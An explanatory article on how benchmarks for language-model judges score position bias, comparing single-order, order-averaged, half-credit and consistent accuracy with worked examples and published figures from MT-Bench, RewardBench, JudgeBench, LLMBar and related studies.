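# How benchmarks for AI judges score response order, and what the scores hide

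## Model judges and the effect of swapping two responses

A model judge is a language model that evaluates the responses of other language models. Its prompt contains a user's question, one or more candidate responses and instructions on what counts as a good answer. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

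The use of model judges spread in 2023 because asking people is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of 58 expert-level human labellers. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. These results gave the method credibility, but the 85% excludes every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses, because Zheng and colleagues counted those as ties.

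The most familiar use of a model judge is to rank models by comparing their answers to the same questions and turning the wins and losses into a leaderboard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses. A judge's verdicts can serve as the reward during training, so that the model learns to produce answers the judge rates highly. A judge can also read several drafts of an answer from a deployed model and pick the one to send. Bad verdicts make a leaderboard misleading, and when used in training they affect how the resulting model behaves.

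### Pairwise judges, pointwise judges and reward models

A pairwise judge reads two responses in one prompt and picks the better one. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time and scores it. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at Meta, and their pointwise judge gives scores from 0 to 10.

A reward model also scores responses, and developers use the scores for training or for choosing among drafts. The classic kind scores each response separately. *JudgeStealer* (2026) represents it as a function R(q, a) of a question q and a response a. Developers train it on pairs in which one response, a⁺, was preferred to another, a⁻, so that R(q, a⁺) tends to be higher than R(q, a⁻). Its criteria are therefore stored in its weights, whereas a prompted judge gets its criteria from the prompt and can be given a new task by changing the instructions.

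Of these, only the pairwise judge is given two responses together, so only its verdict can change when they are swapped. People still use pairwise judges because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a judge that grades answers one at a time may miss a subtle difference between two close ones, and absolute scores probably drift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. But comparing every pair takes many judgments. With 30 models, each question has 435 pairs to compare.

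### How a judge benchmark works

Researchers test a judge on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. Each item has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses the common terms "chosen" and "rejected" for the better and worse responses and, like many such evaluations, leaves out ties. The basic score is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's choice matches the label.

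The labels come from several sources. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three of the best-known sets. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, with verdicts from human experts; 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness rather than taste; and 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench. A pair needs no separate labelling if the worse response is produced deliberately. Whitehouse and colleagues did this for training data. They had a model distort the user's instruction and then answer the distorted version, or, for mathematics problems, they kept a sampled solution that did not reach the known answer.

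None of this settles which response goes first in the judge's prompt. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision turns out to matter.

### One pair in two orders

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when two answers were swapped. The question was about business etiquette in Japan, and the answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the open model Vicuna-13B, listed much the same tips on bowing, business cards, gifts and dining. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 picked it as more detailed and better organized, and cited its advice on dress code and language. When the same answers were shown with Vicuna's first, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's as more detailed and broader in its range of topics, and described GPT-3.5's as more concise. Both explanations seem plausible, so a person who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the order had affected the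 verdict.

Unlike that pair, a benchmark pair has a label, and the two runs on it can end in four ways. The last column gives a hypothetical judge's results on 100 pairs.

| Verdict when the better response is in slot 1 | Verdict when the better response is in slot 2 | Outcome | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Right twice | C | 50 |
| Slot 2 | Slot 1 | Wrong twice | W | 20 |
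| Slot 1 | Slot 1 | First-slot flip | F₁ | 22 |
| Slot 2 | Slot 2 | Second-slot flip | F₂ | 8 |

C is the consistent accuracy, W the consistent error rate, and F = F₁ + F₂ the flip rate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a flip as a change in which response the judge prefers, which happens when the judge names the same slot in both orders. If the judge always returns a valid verdict and cannot call a tie, every pair falls into exactly one row, so C + W + F = 1.

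The accuracies in the two orders follow directly. If the better response always sits in slot 1, the judge is right on the C pairs and also on every first-slot flip, so its accuracy is C + F₁. If the better response always sits in slot 2, accuracy is C + F₂. The mean of the two is the order-averaged accuracy:

(C + F₁ + C + F₂) / 2 = C + F/2

Average accuracy counts each flipped pair as half correct, because the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. The hypothetical judge is right in both orders on 50% of pairs (C), wrong in both on 20% (W), and flips on 30% (F). Its accuracy is 72% when the better response comes first and 58% when it comes second, for an average of 65%. Of those 65 points, 50 come from pairs on which it chose the better response in both orders, and 15 come from pairs on which it chose the same position both times.

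The same table gives two more quantities. Decided-pair precision, C / (C + W), is how often the judge is right when it picks the same response in both orders, which here is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. Net position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first slot is from one half. The invented judge gives 114 of its 200 verdicts to slot 1, which is 57%, so its net bias is 7 points. In general, net bias is half the difference between F₁ and F₂. A judge with 15 flips each way would therefore have no net bias but would still pick a different response after the swap on 30 pairs in 100.

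Many researchers report "consistency", a term that can mislead. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines position consistency as the share of cases in which the judge prefers the same response after the swap. Without ties, this equals C + W, so it includes consistent mistakes, which can be numerous and can't be detected without labels. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most consistent on mathematics and coding questions, at 86%. Yet in a separate test on ten mathematics questions, with both orders of each pair, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments.

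### The measurements of 2023

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence of a large order effect. It compared the answers of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. The judge was instructed to score both answers from 1 to 10 and not to let their order affect its judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of the questions when its answers came first and on 82.5% when they came second. The two orders gave conflicting results on 66 of the 80 questions.

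GPT-4 did better as a judge, but its verdicts still conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions when the responses were swapped. It gave Vicuna a win rate of 51.3% in the first position and 23.8% in the second. When Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's conflicts fell to 4, and Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both orders. Matching win rates therefore don't rule out order effects, since four verdicts changed here. As a judge, ChatGPT still conflicted with itself on 42 of the 80 questions in the Alpaca comparison.

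Wang and colleagues also tested a fix. They asked the judge to explain itself before scoring, sampled several sets of scores, and averaged each answer's scores over both orders. The answer with the higher average won. To check the results, three of them labelled the 80 comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority was 60.9% with six samples in a single order and 62.5% with three samples in each order, at the same cost. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Agreement was higher with the swap for both judges, but the differences amount to between one and three questions out of 80.

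Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test a few weeks later. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent after the swap | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
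| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

(The remainder, at most 2.5%, is output in the wrong format.) Since both answers came from the same model, there was no better response and no label, so the test measures flips and cannot separate C from W. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is also close to a worst case, because even people sometimes could not tell the answers apart. With answers from different models, GPT-4's consistency rose to 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, and to 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

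### Order effects in later judges

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem has shrunk only for some judges and on some pairs. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues introduced SAGE, a test suite that checks judges for self-contradiction and needs no human labels. In a preliminary check of three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These rates include more than flips, because SAGE allows ties and counts a tie in one order with a winner in the other as inconsistent. Even so, a judge that guessed evenly among "first", "second" and "tie" would be inconsistent on only two thirds of pairs. Random wavering with no preference for either position cannot produce a rate as high as Llama3's.

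Stronger judges did much better in the main SAGE test, as long as the answers were easy to tell apart. On the easy set, where the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3%. On the hard set, where a single capable model wrote all the answers, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.6%. Feng and colleagues also had graduate students judge a sample of the same material and found inconsistency of 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard one. Different students saw the two orders, so those figures combine order effects with disagreement between people.

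In 2026, Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges, some of them released that spring, and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the same models might flip at a different rate when they reason first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between two summaries of the same news article, with no ties allowed and the summaries nearly equal in length. Flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. Shi and colleagues had already found, with 15 judges and over 150,000 judgments, that the gap in quality between two responses strongly affects how often a judge flips. A judge's flip rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the set of pairs used to measure it.

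### Three ways to turn the outcomes into a score

Finding a flip normally takes two runs of the judge on the same pair, which doubles the bill. (*Will the Judge Flip?* explores a way around this, with simple classifiers that read a judge's internal activations during one run and predict whether the swap would change the verdict.) Benchmark builders have settled on three conventions:

- Single-order accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the judge sees each pair once, in one order, which is how Whitehouse and colleagues report RewardBench.
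- Order-averaged accuracy is the mean over both orders, the choice in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).
- Consistent accuracy gives credit only when the judge picks the better response in both orders, and Whitehouse and colleagues use it for JudgeBench.

The invented judge gets 50 pairs right in both orders, 20 wrong in both, and 30 right in only one. It would score about 65% if each pair were shown in one random order, with the exact figure depending on the orders drawn. It would score exactly 65% if the results from both orders were averaged, and 50% if it had to be right in both.

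## Showing each pair once, in a fixed or random order

Running the judge once per pair takes the least compute, and it became the convention on benchmarks whose designers had no reason to think about order. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these, RewardBench, to test reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456, with trick questions and answers that narrowly miss the point), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431, on code and mathematics).

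The reward model scores the chosen response and the rejected response separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher, so random scores would give 50%. Lambert and colleagues also tested models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which have no separate scoring part. They scored each response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the model it started from. Neither calculation has a first or second slot, so the verdict can't flip with order, and accuracy equals C.

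### Pairwise judges on a reward-model benchmark

Lambert and colleagues ran prompted judges on the same items as the reward models and listed their scores together. On the four main sections, the best reward model, ArmoRM, averages 90.8%, and the best prompted judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averages 88.1%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a pairwise judge gets credit for about half of the pairs on which its verdict changes with the order. If Gemini's verdict changed on 10% of the pairs, only about 83 of its 88 points would come from pairs that it judges correctly in both orders, whereas all of ArmoRM's points come from such pairs.

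Lambert and colleagues mention the extra computation and model-specific prompts that prompted judges need, but not the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues report that the official released script for these judges randomizes the order for each item. They used the same procedure, with 42 as the random seed.

A pairwise judge can also fail to give a verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chat Hard in which the user asks whether a thumb war is violent. The judge RRM-7B, which reasons at length before deciding, got stuck on whether the question was about war in general and never chose a response. RewardBench's published rule compares two scores and doesn't specify how to score a missing verdict. Giving half credit instead of none raises accuracy by half the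 share of missing verdicts. A judge that fails to answer on 2.5% of pairs would therefore gain 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

Whitehouse and colleagues use a single random ordering for RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench, and call this "consistent with prior work". Like RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench come from research on reward models. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), uses 12 metrics in 12 domains to predict how good a language model a given reward model would produce. One part of PPE contains human votes from 16,038 comparisons between 20 models, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The other part, PPE Correctness, has about 12,700 pairs in which one response is verifiably right, taken from tests such as MATH and IFEval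 (instructions whose fulfilment a program can check). RM-Bench has about 4,000 items and tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores differences of style.

The convention probably arose because people who train judges kept the habit of recording one result per item from reward models, and a random order was the simplest way to get one result from a pairwise judge. RewardBench's own scoring rule is very unlikely to be the prior work behind the convention, because that rule doesn't involve response order.

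### When the better response always has the same slot

The shuffle is easy to leave out. RewardBench's data list the prompt, then the chosen response, then the rejected one, and code that reads them in that order puts every better response in slot 1. Accuracy is then C + F₁, which on such a set equals the share of verdicts for slot 1. A judge that always picks slot 1 scores 100% without reading anything, and one that always picks slot 2 scores 0%. The invented judge scores 72% in this order and 58% with the rejected response first. Both scores look plausible, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the missing shuffle.

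Norman and colleagues ran into this problem through a different statistic. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between judge and labels, and pₑ is the agreement to expect from how often each of them uses each answer. Suppose every label is "slot 1" and the judge names slot 1 on a share a of the pairs. Observed agreement is a. Expected agreement is also a, because the labels never vary. The numerator is zero, and so is kappa, however good the judge is. (If the judge names slot 1 every time, kappa is undefined.)

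Norman and colleagues found that the standard loader for running prompted judges on RewardBench puts every chosen response first, which produces a kappa of zero for every judge. Before testing the newest models, they had predicted that kappa on RewardBench would stay below 0.05. After they shuffled the response order in each item, it ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across 21 judges, and they recorded the prediction as refuted. The fixed order had caused the zeros, and the pairs themselves were usable. A team that reports only accuracy would not see the zero kappa, and could publish the share of verdicts for the first response as a measure of skill.

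How far this can distort a result depends on the judge, and Xu and colleagues measured it for five of them. Their own system, Rubric-ARM, uses one model to write a list of criteria for the prompt and a second to compare the two responses against it. The others are RRM-7B, two versions of a reasoning judge called RM-R1-7B, and Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also writes criteria. Xu and colleagues ran each judge with the responses in the dataset's own order, with every pair swapped, and with a random order for each pair. These are the accuracies on the IFEval part of PPE:

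| Judge | First fixed order | Second fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

RRM-7B is the worst of the five judges in one fixed order and the best in the other. The same thing happens on IFBench, another instruction-following set, where its score goes from 30.2% to 74.2%. A gap that large requires the better responses to be mostly in one position. If they are all in one position, RRM-7B picks the response in the position it favours in about 73% of its verdicts.

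The two fixed-order scores also limit how often the judge can be right in both orders. For RRM-7B on PPE-IFEval, that is at most 29.6% of the pairs, its score in the worse order. It must get at least 46.2% of the pairs right in one order and wrong in the other. RRM-7B strongly prefers one slot, but shuffling the order cancels out that preference, so its random-order score of 51.0% looks like that of a judge that guesses.

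The other judges' scores changed less. On InfoBench, which also tests instruction following, the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B fell from 81.8% to 69.9% after the swap, and the DeepSeek version fell from 78.3% to 68.4%. Rubric-ARM's scores differed by no more than 1.8 points on any of the six sets. Xu and colleagues credit this partly to shuffling the two responses during training.

Rubric-ARM's similar scores in the two fixed orders are good evidence that it has little net position bias. They are weaker evidence that it seldom flips its verdict when the order changes, because flips in opposite directions cancel out of the difference between the scores. On FollowBench, the Qwen version of RM-R1-7B scored 57.1% in one order and 56.3% in the other, which is consistent with a flip rate anywhere from about 1% to 86%. Rubric-ARM's scores on RewardBench's Chat section, 89.9% and 88.4%, allow a narrower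 range, from 1.5% to about 22%. Its judge also samples its output with some randomness (a temperature of 1.0), so part of even these small differences may be unrelated to order.

### What a random order removes

Drawing the order at random for each pair removes the systematic advantage. A judge that always picks slot 1 then scores about 50%, as it should. In general, the expected score is C + F/2, which equals the order-averaged accuracy but requires half as many judgments.

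One verdict per pair doesn't show whether the judge would flip if the order were reversed, but the score does set some limits. If A is the expected accuracy, then C, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, lies between 2A − 1 and A (or between 0 and A if A is below one half), and the flip rate cannot exceed 2(1 − A). A score of 65% could come from a judge that never flips and is right on 65% of pairs, or from one that is right in both orders on 30% and flips on the rest. At 94%, the range for C is only 88% to 94%. Single-order accuracy therefore leaves much unknown about weak judges and on hard sets, but little when nearly every verdict is right.

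Xu and colleagues seem to have recognized the limitation, at least where it could have harmed training. Their main accuracy table uses the random order. But when they used Rubric-ARM's verdicts to train another model, they ran the judge in both orders and either discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts or averaged the two results.

### How much luck is in the shuffle

A random order also adds noise, and its size is easy to work out for a deterministic judge, one that always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. Take N pairs. The CN pairs that the judge gets right in both orders earn a point however the shuffle falls, and the WN pairs that it gets wrong in both never do. Only the FN flipped pairs depend on the draw. Each is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1/4. The draws are independent, so the number of correct verdicts has variance FN/4. Dividing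 by N² gives the variance of the accuracy, F/4N, and therefore

standard deviation = √(F / 4N)

If two judges flip on different pairs, or see separately drawn orders, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. The last column below gives twice the standard deviation of that difference for two judges with the same flip rate, which is a reasonable threshold for taking a gap seriously. The flip rates are illustrative.

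| Number of pairs | Flip rate | Noise in one score | Gap that luck seldom produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (JudgeBench) | 27.7% | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 2,985 (RewardBench) | 10% | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 4,000 (RM-Bench) | 20% | 0.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 12,700 (PPE Correctness) | 36.8% | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |

RewardBench's headline score is slightly noisier than this because it averages sections of unequal size. One flipped pair in Chat moves the average of the four main sections by 0.07 points, while one flipped coding pair moves it by 0.013. If a judge flips on 10% of pairs in every section, the standard deviation of its headline score is 0.33 points instead of 0.29. Scores for single sections vary much more. If a judge flips on 30% of Chat Hard pairs, its score on that section has a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

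On very small sets, the noise can obscure the effect the shuffle is supposed to average out. RRM-7B scored 53.8% and 64.7% on FollowBench in the two fixed orders, and 65.5% in the random one, which is higher than either. Nearly all the FollowBench scores Xu and colleagues report are multiples of 1/119, so the set probably has 119 pairs. With so few pairs, the shuffle alone could move RRM-7B's score by up to 4 points in a typical draw.

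Whether the noise from response order changes a ranking depends on how close the judges' scores are. Norman and colleagues showed each JudgeBench pair once to measure accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6%, Llama 3.3 70B 66.4% and Qwen 3 8B 64.5%. Their flip rates, from separate runs in both orders, were 38.0%, 25.3% and 36.7%. The first two judges differ by 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so another draw of the order could easily reverse them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and flipped on only 2.0% of the pairs, so its score would move by about 0.4 points. On RewardBench, seven of their judges scored between 93.7% and 94.4%. At that accuracy, none of them can have a flip rate much above 12%, but this could still add up to about 0.3 points of noise to each score, so their order within the group means very little.

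On larger benchmarks, random ordering usually has too little effect to explain one judge's lead over another, unless the lead is narrow. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge beat the Llama model they trained it from by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, which is more than any plausible shuffle would produce. On the human-preference part of PPE, which has 10,200 pairs, it led by 66.3% to 65.9%. If both judges change their verdicts with the response order on 30% of those pairs, that 0.4-point lead is about one standard deviation of the gap that shuffling alone would produce.

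Fixing the random seed makes a score reproducible but doesn't reduce the effect of luck on it. Everyone who runs RewardBench with the same seed gets the same draw, so a judge that benefits from the draw will benefit every time, and repeating the run won't reveal this. A shared seed does help when comparing similar judges. If two judges flip on the same pair towards the same slot, the draw affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. If they flip towards opposite slots, the draw raises one score whenever it lowers the other, which makes the difference noisier than it would be with separate draws. Another simple precaution is to place the better response first on exactly half of the pairs. This reduces the variance from F/4N to roughly (F − (F₁ − F₂)²)/4N. It guarantees a score of 50% to a judge that always picks the same slot, but does little for most others. For the invented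 judge, F falls from 0.30 to an effective 0.28.

There is still a respectable case for showing each pair once. The usual standard error of an accuracy, √(A(1 − A)/N), treats the pairs as a sample from a larger population and already includes the noise from shuffling the order. For the invented judge, with A = 65% and F = 30%, the shuffle accounts for a third of the variance and the choice of pairs for the rest. Judging 2N different pairs once each takes as many runs as judging N pairs in both orders, but it estimates average accuracy more precisely as long as F is below 2A(1 − A), which is 45.5% here. This is because a second run on the same pair usually adds less information than a run on a new one. The argument fails for a judge whose flip rate is above the limit, as RRM-7B's may well be on PPE-IFEval, where the limit is about 50%. It also assumes that more labelled pairs exist and that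 average accuracy is the quantity of interest. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so once a judge has seen them all, the obvious use for a second run is to swap the order.

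## Averaging over both orders and giving half credit

Once a judge has seen every pair in both orders, a benchmark has two verdicts per pair and needs a rule for combining them. The most lenient rule is to average the judge's accuracy across the two orders. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, scored judges this way on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. They adapted 100 of the pairs from existing preference data. In the other 319, the wrong response is often the more polished one. For example, one instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response is a single sentence about the independence referendum, and the wrong one is a long paragraph about the region that never mentions the vote. The labels are unusually reliable, since two experts agreed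 on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy and the agreement between orders (C + W). The last three columns here come from those two numbers. The flip rate F is 1 minus the agreement, C is the average accuracy minus F/2, and W is the agreement minus C.

| Judge and prompting method | Average accuracy | Agreement | C | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules | 83.7% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
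| GPT-4, rules and synthesis | 83.0% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, rules, criteria and reference | 49.9% | 64.6% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Falcon-180B, rules and reasoning | 51.7% | 12.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 88.0% |

All four prompts contain general rules, such as putting the instruction first. In the "synthesis" method, the judge gives its reasoning and a conclusion for each order. If the two conclusions conflict, it reads both sets of reasoning and decides again. The LLaMA-2 judge writes its own criteria and answer before comparing the responses.

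By average accuracy, Falcon beats LLaMA-2 by 1.8 points, although it is right in both orders on only about a quarter as many pairs. Zeng and colleagues left Falcon out of their main results because of its low agreement rate. In the GPT-4 rows, synthesis removed 5.7 points of flips, of which about 2 became correct in both orders and 3.6 became wrong in both, so average accuracy fell slightly while C rose. With a similar synthesis step, the average for Google's PaLM2 fell from 68.8% to 67.4% while C rose from about 56% to 61%.

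### Ties and half points

Zheng and colleagues used a different rule for MT-Bench. A model wins a comparison only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders. If the judge's preference changes with the order, the comparison is a tie. They call this the conservative approach, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) score their benchmark, JETTS, by giving 1 point to a response that wins in both orders and 0 to the loser. If the preference changes with the order, each response gets half a point.

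Half credit sounds stricter than averaging, but the total is the same. Here is a judge's record on five invented pairs:

| Pair | Better response in slot 1 | Better response in slot 2 | Mean of the two verdicts | Half-credit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
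| Total | 4 right | 2 right | 3 | 3 |

The judge scores 80% in one order and 40% in the other, which average to 60%. Half credit gives it 3 points out of 5, also 60%. The two methods agree for any set of forced choices, because a flip always contains one right verdict and one wrong one. The score does depend on how much credit a flip earns. If a flip earns nothing, this judge scores 40%, which is C. If the benchmark drops flips, the judge scores 2 out of 3, which is decided-pair precision.

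The MT-Bench results show how much this choice matters. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the 859 votes where neither called a tie. When Zheng and colleagues included ties and flips, agreement was 66% on 1,343 votes, so on the additional 484 votes GPT-4 and the human agreed about a third of the time. Chance agreement in this setup is 33%, since there are three possible verdicts, and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. On crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with people 87%, 83% and 84% of the time without ties, but 64%, 54% and 53% with them. Much of GPT-4's advantage was that more of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

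JETTS instead uses the half points to help select a response. The judge compares ten responses that one model gave to the same prompt, running each of the 45 pairs in both orders for a total of 90 runs, and the response with the most points wins. A judge that always picks slot 1 would give every response 4.5 points, so a random tie-break would decide the winner. Zhou and colleagues score the winning response on a scale where 0 is the quality of the model's default answer and 1 is perfect selection. The best of the ten judges got 0.18. Random selection gets −0.19, and a judge whose choice always flips with the order would do no better on average.

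Averaging and half credit can give different scores when the judge has more than two possible verdicts. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, averages the two outcomes, so a win in one order and a tie in the other scores 0.75. Under MT-Bench's rule, the same pair counts as a tie and scores 0.5. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares hypotheses proposed by different models, uses a five-step scale from significantly better (1) to significantly worse (0). A response that is significantly better in one order and slightly worse in the other gets (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. The benchmark marks such a pair as inconsistent but still uses the score.

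Another variant averages the judge's scores across both orders before picking a winner, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023. Suppose a judge rates the better response 90% likely to be the better one when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the mean is 60%, so the pair earns a full point. With 60% and 10%, the mean is 35% and the pair earns nothing. Pairs without a flip keep their verdict, because the mean of two numbers on the same side of 50% is also on that side. Accuracy can therefore be anywhere from C to C + F, depending on how often, in pairs that flip, the judge is more confident in the order it gets right. This score measures the two runs combined as a single judge, which is fine if people will use the judge that way.

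### How much an average can hide

The limits on C for a single random order apply to the average accuracy a as well. They follow from a = C + F/2 and C + W + F = 1, which give

F = 2(a − C)

W = 1 + C − 2a

Neither can be negative. The first equation therefore requires C to be at most a, and the second requires it to be at least 2a − 1. C can't be negative either, so

max(0, 2a − 1) ≤ C ≤ a

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible C | Highest possible C | Highest possible flip rate |
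|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 10% |

C is at the low end of each range if every wrong verdict belongs to a flip, and at the high end if none does. When the average a is at least 50%, the range is as wide as the error rate, 1 − a. A judge that averages 60% may therefore be right in both orders on 20% to 60% of pairs. Falcon's average on LLMBar was consistent with a C between 3.4% and 51.7%, and the true value was 7.7%.

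Publishing the accuracy in each order narrows the range, as it did for RRM-7B. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports both accuracies for judges that compare images, using HPDv3, a set of human preferences. GPT-5 got 88.7% in the original order and 56.1% after the swap. Its headline score is the average, 72.4%, but GPT-5 can't have been right in both orders on more than 56.1% of pairs, and it must have changed its verdict on at least 32.6%.

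Requiring the right verdict in both orders, instead of averaging, would reverse one of the paper's comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging by criteria that a model had written in advance, averaged 78.3% and beat HPSv3, a reward model that scores each image separately, which got 76.9%. But Gemini's accuracy after the swap was only 64.4%, so under the stricter rule it would trail HPSv3 by at least 12 points. A version whose criteria drew on examples of human preferences scored 95.2% before the swap and 86.3% after it. It was therefore right in both orders at least 81.5% of the time, and it beats HPSv3 under either rule.

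### When the average is the right number

There is still a good argument for averaging, because most people who run a pairwise judge want to know which of two models gives better answers overall and don't care about any single verdict. Running every comparison in both orders puts each model in the favoured slot equally often, so any preference for one slot cancels out. Random order has the same effect on average, which is why Zheng and colleagues thought it could work at a large scale, but with both orders the balance doesn't depend on chance.

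Half a point can also be a sensible estimate for the individual pair, because flips are most common when two responses are close in quality. For example, a judge's verdict might depend on the quality difference d between the responses, plus a constant bonus b for whichever comes first. This judge picks the better response in both orders when d is larger than b, and flips when d is smaller. A flip then means that the responses differ by less than b, so calling it a draw loses little if b is small. Averaging this judge's scores would work even better, because the mean of d + b and d − b is d.

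If the user will also average over both orders or randomise the order, and needs only a total over many pairs, average accuracy is the right quantity for a benchmark to report. Strict scoring would penalise the judge for flips that cancel out in that total.

Half credit is weakest when the bonus b is large, because the judge then also flips on pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality, and half a point treats those responses as equal. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts ties on pairs with a moderate quality gap as lost resolution, and ties that come from flips should count the same way.

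Swapping positions also doesn't remove the judge's slot preference from individual verdicts. In *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament that tests language models as therapists, the first slot won 56.8% of comparisons and the second won 37.5% when swapping was the only precaution. If every pair ran in both orders, the order must have affected at least 19% of pairs. When the judge saw the two sessions in alternating slices, the slots won 47.4% and 46.0%. This reduced the net bias, but many verdicts could still flip with the order, in opposite directions that cancel out.

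### Flips pull win rates towards 50%

Suppose one model wins a share p of the pairs on which the judge doesn't flip. With half a point for each flip, its win rate is

w = (1 − F)p + F/2

and therefore

w − 1/2 = (1 − F)(p − 1/2)

Giving half credit when the judge flips shrinks every lead over 50% in proportion to the flip rate. A model that wins 80% of the decided pairs gets a win rate of 77% if the judge flips on 10% of pairs, and 68% if it flips on 40%. Among the judges tested by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest flip rate (24%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest (53%). A model that wins 70% of decided pairs would show a lead of about 15 points over 50% with the first judge and about 9 with the second.

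The comparison of Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT by Wang and colleagues is an extreme case. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rates of 2.5% and 82.5% in the two slots average to 42.5%, which looks fairly close. But 2.5% is only two questions, so Vicuna won at most two in both orders, and almost all of its 42.5% comes from half points for questions it won in only one order. On the 14 questions where the two orders agreed, Vicuna was far behind.

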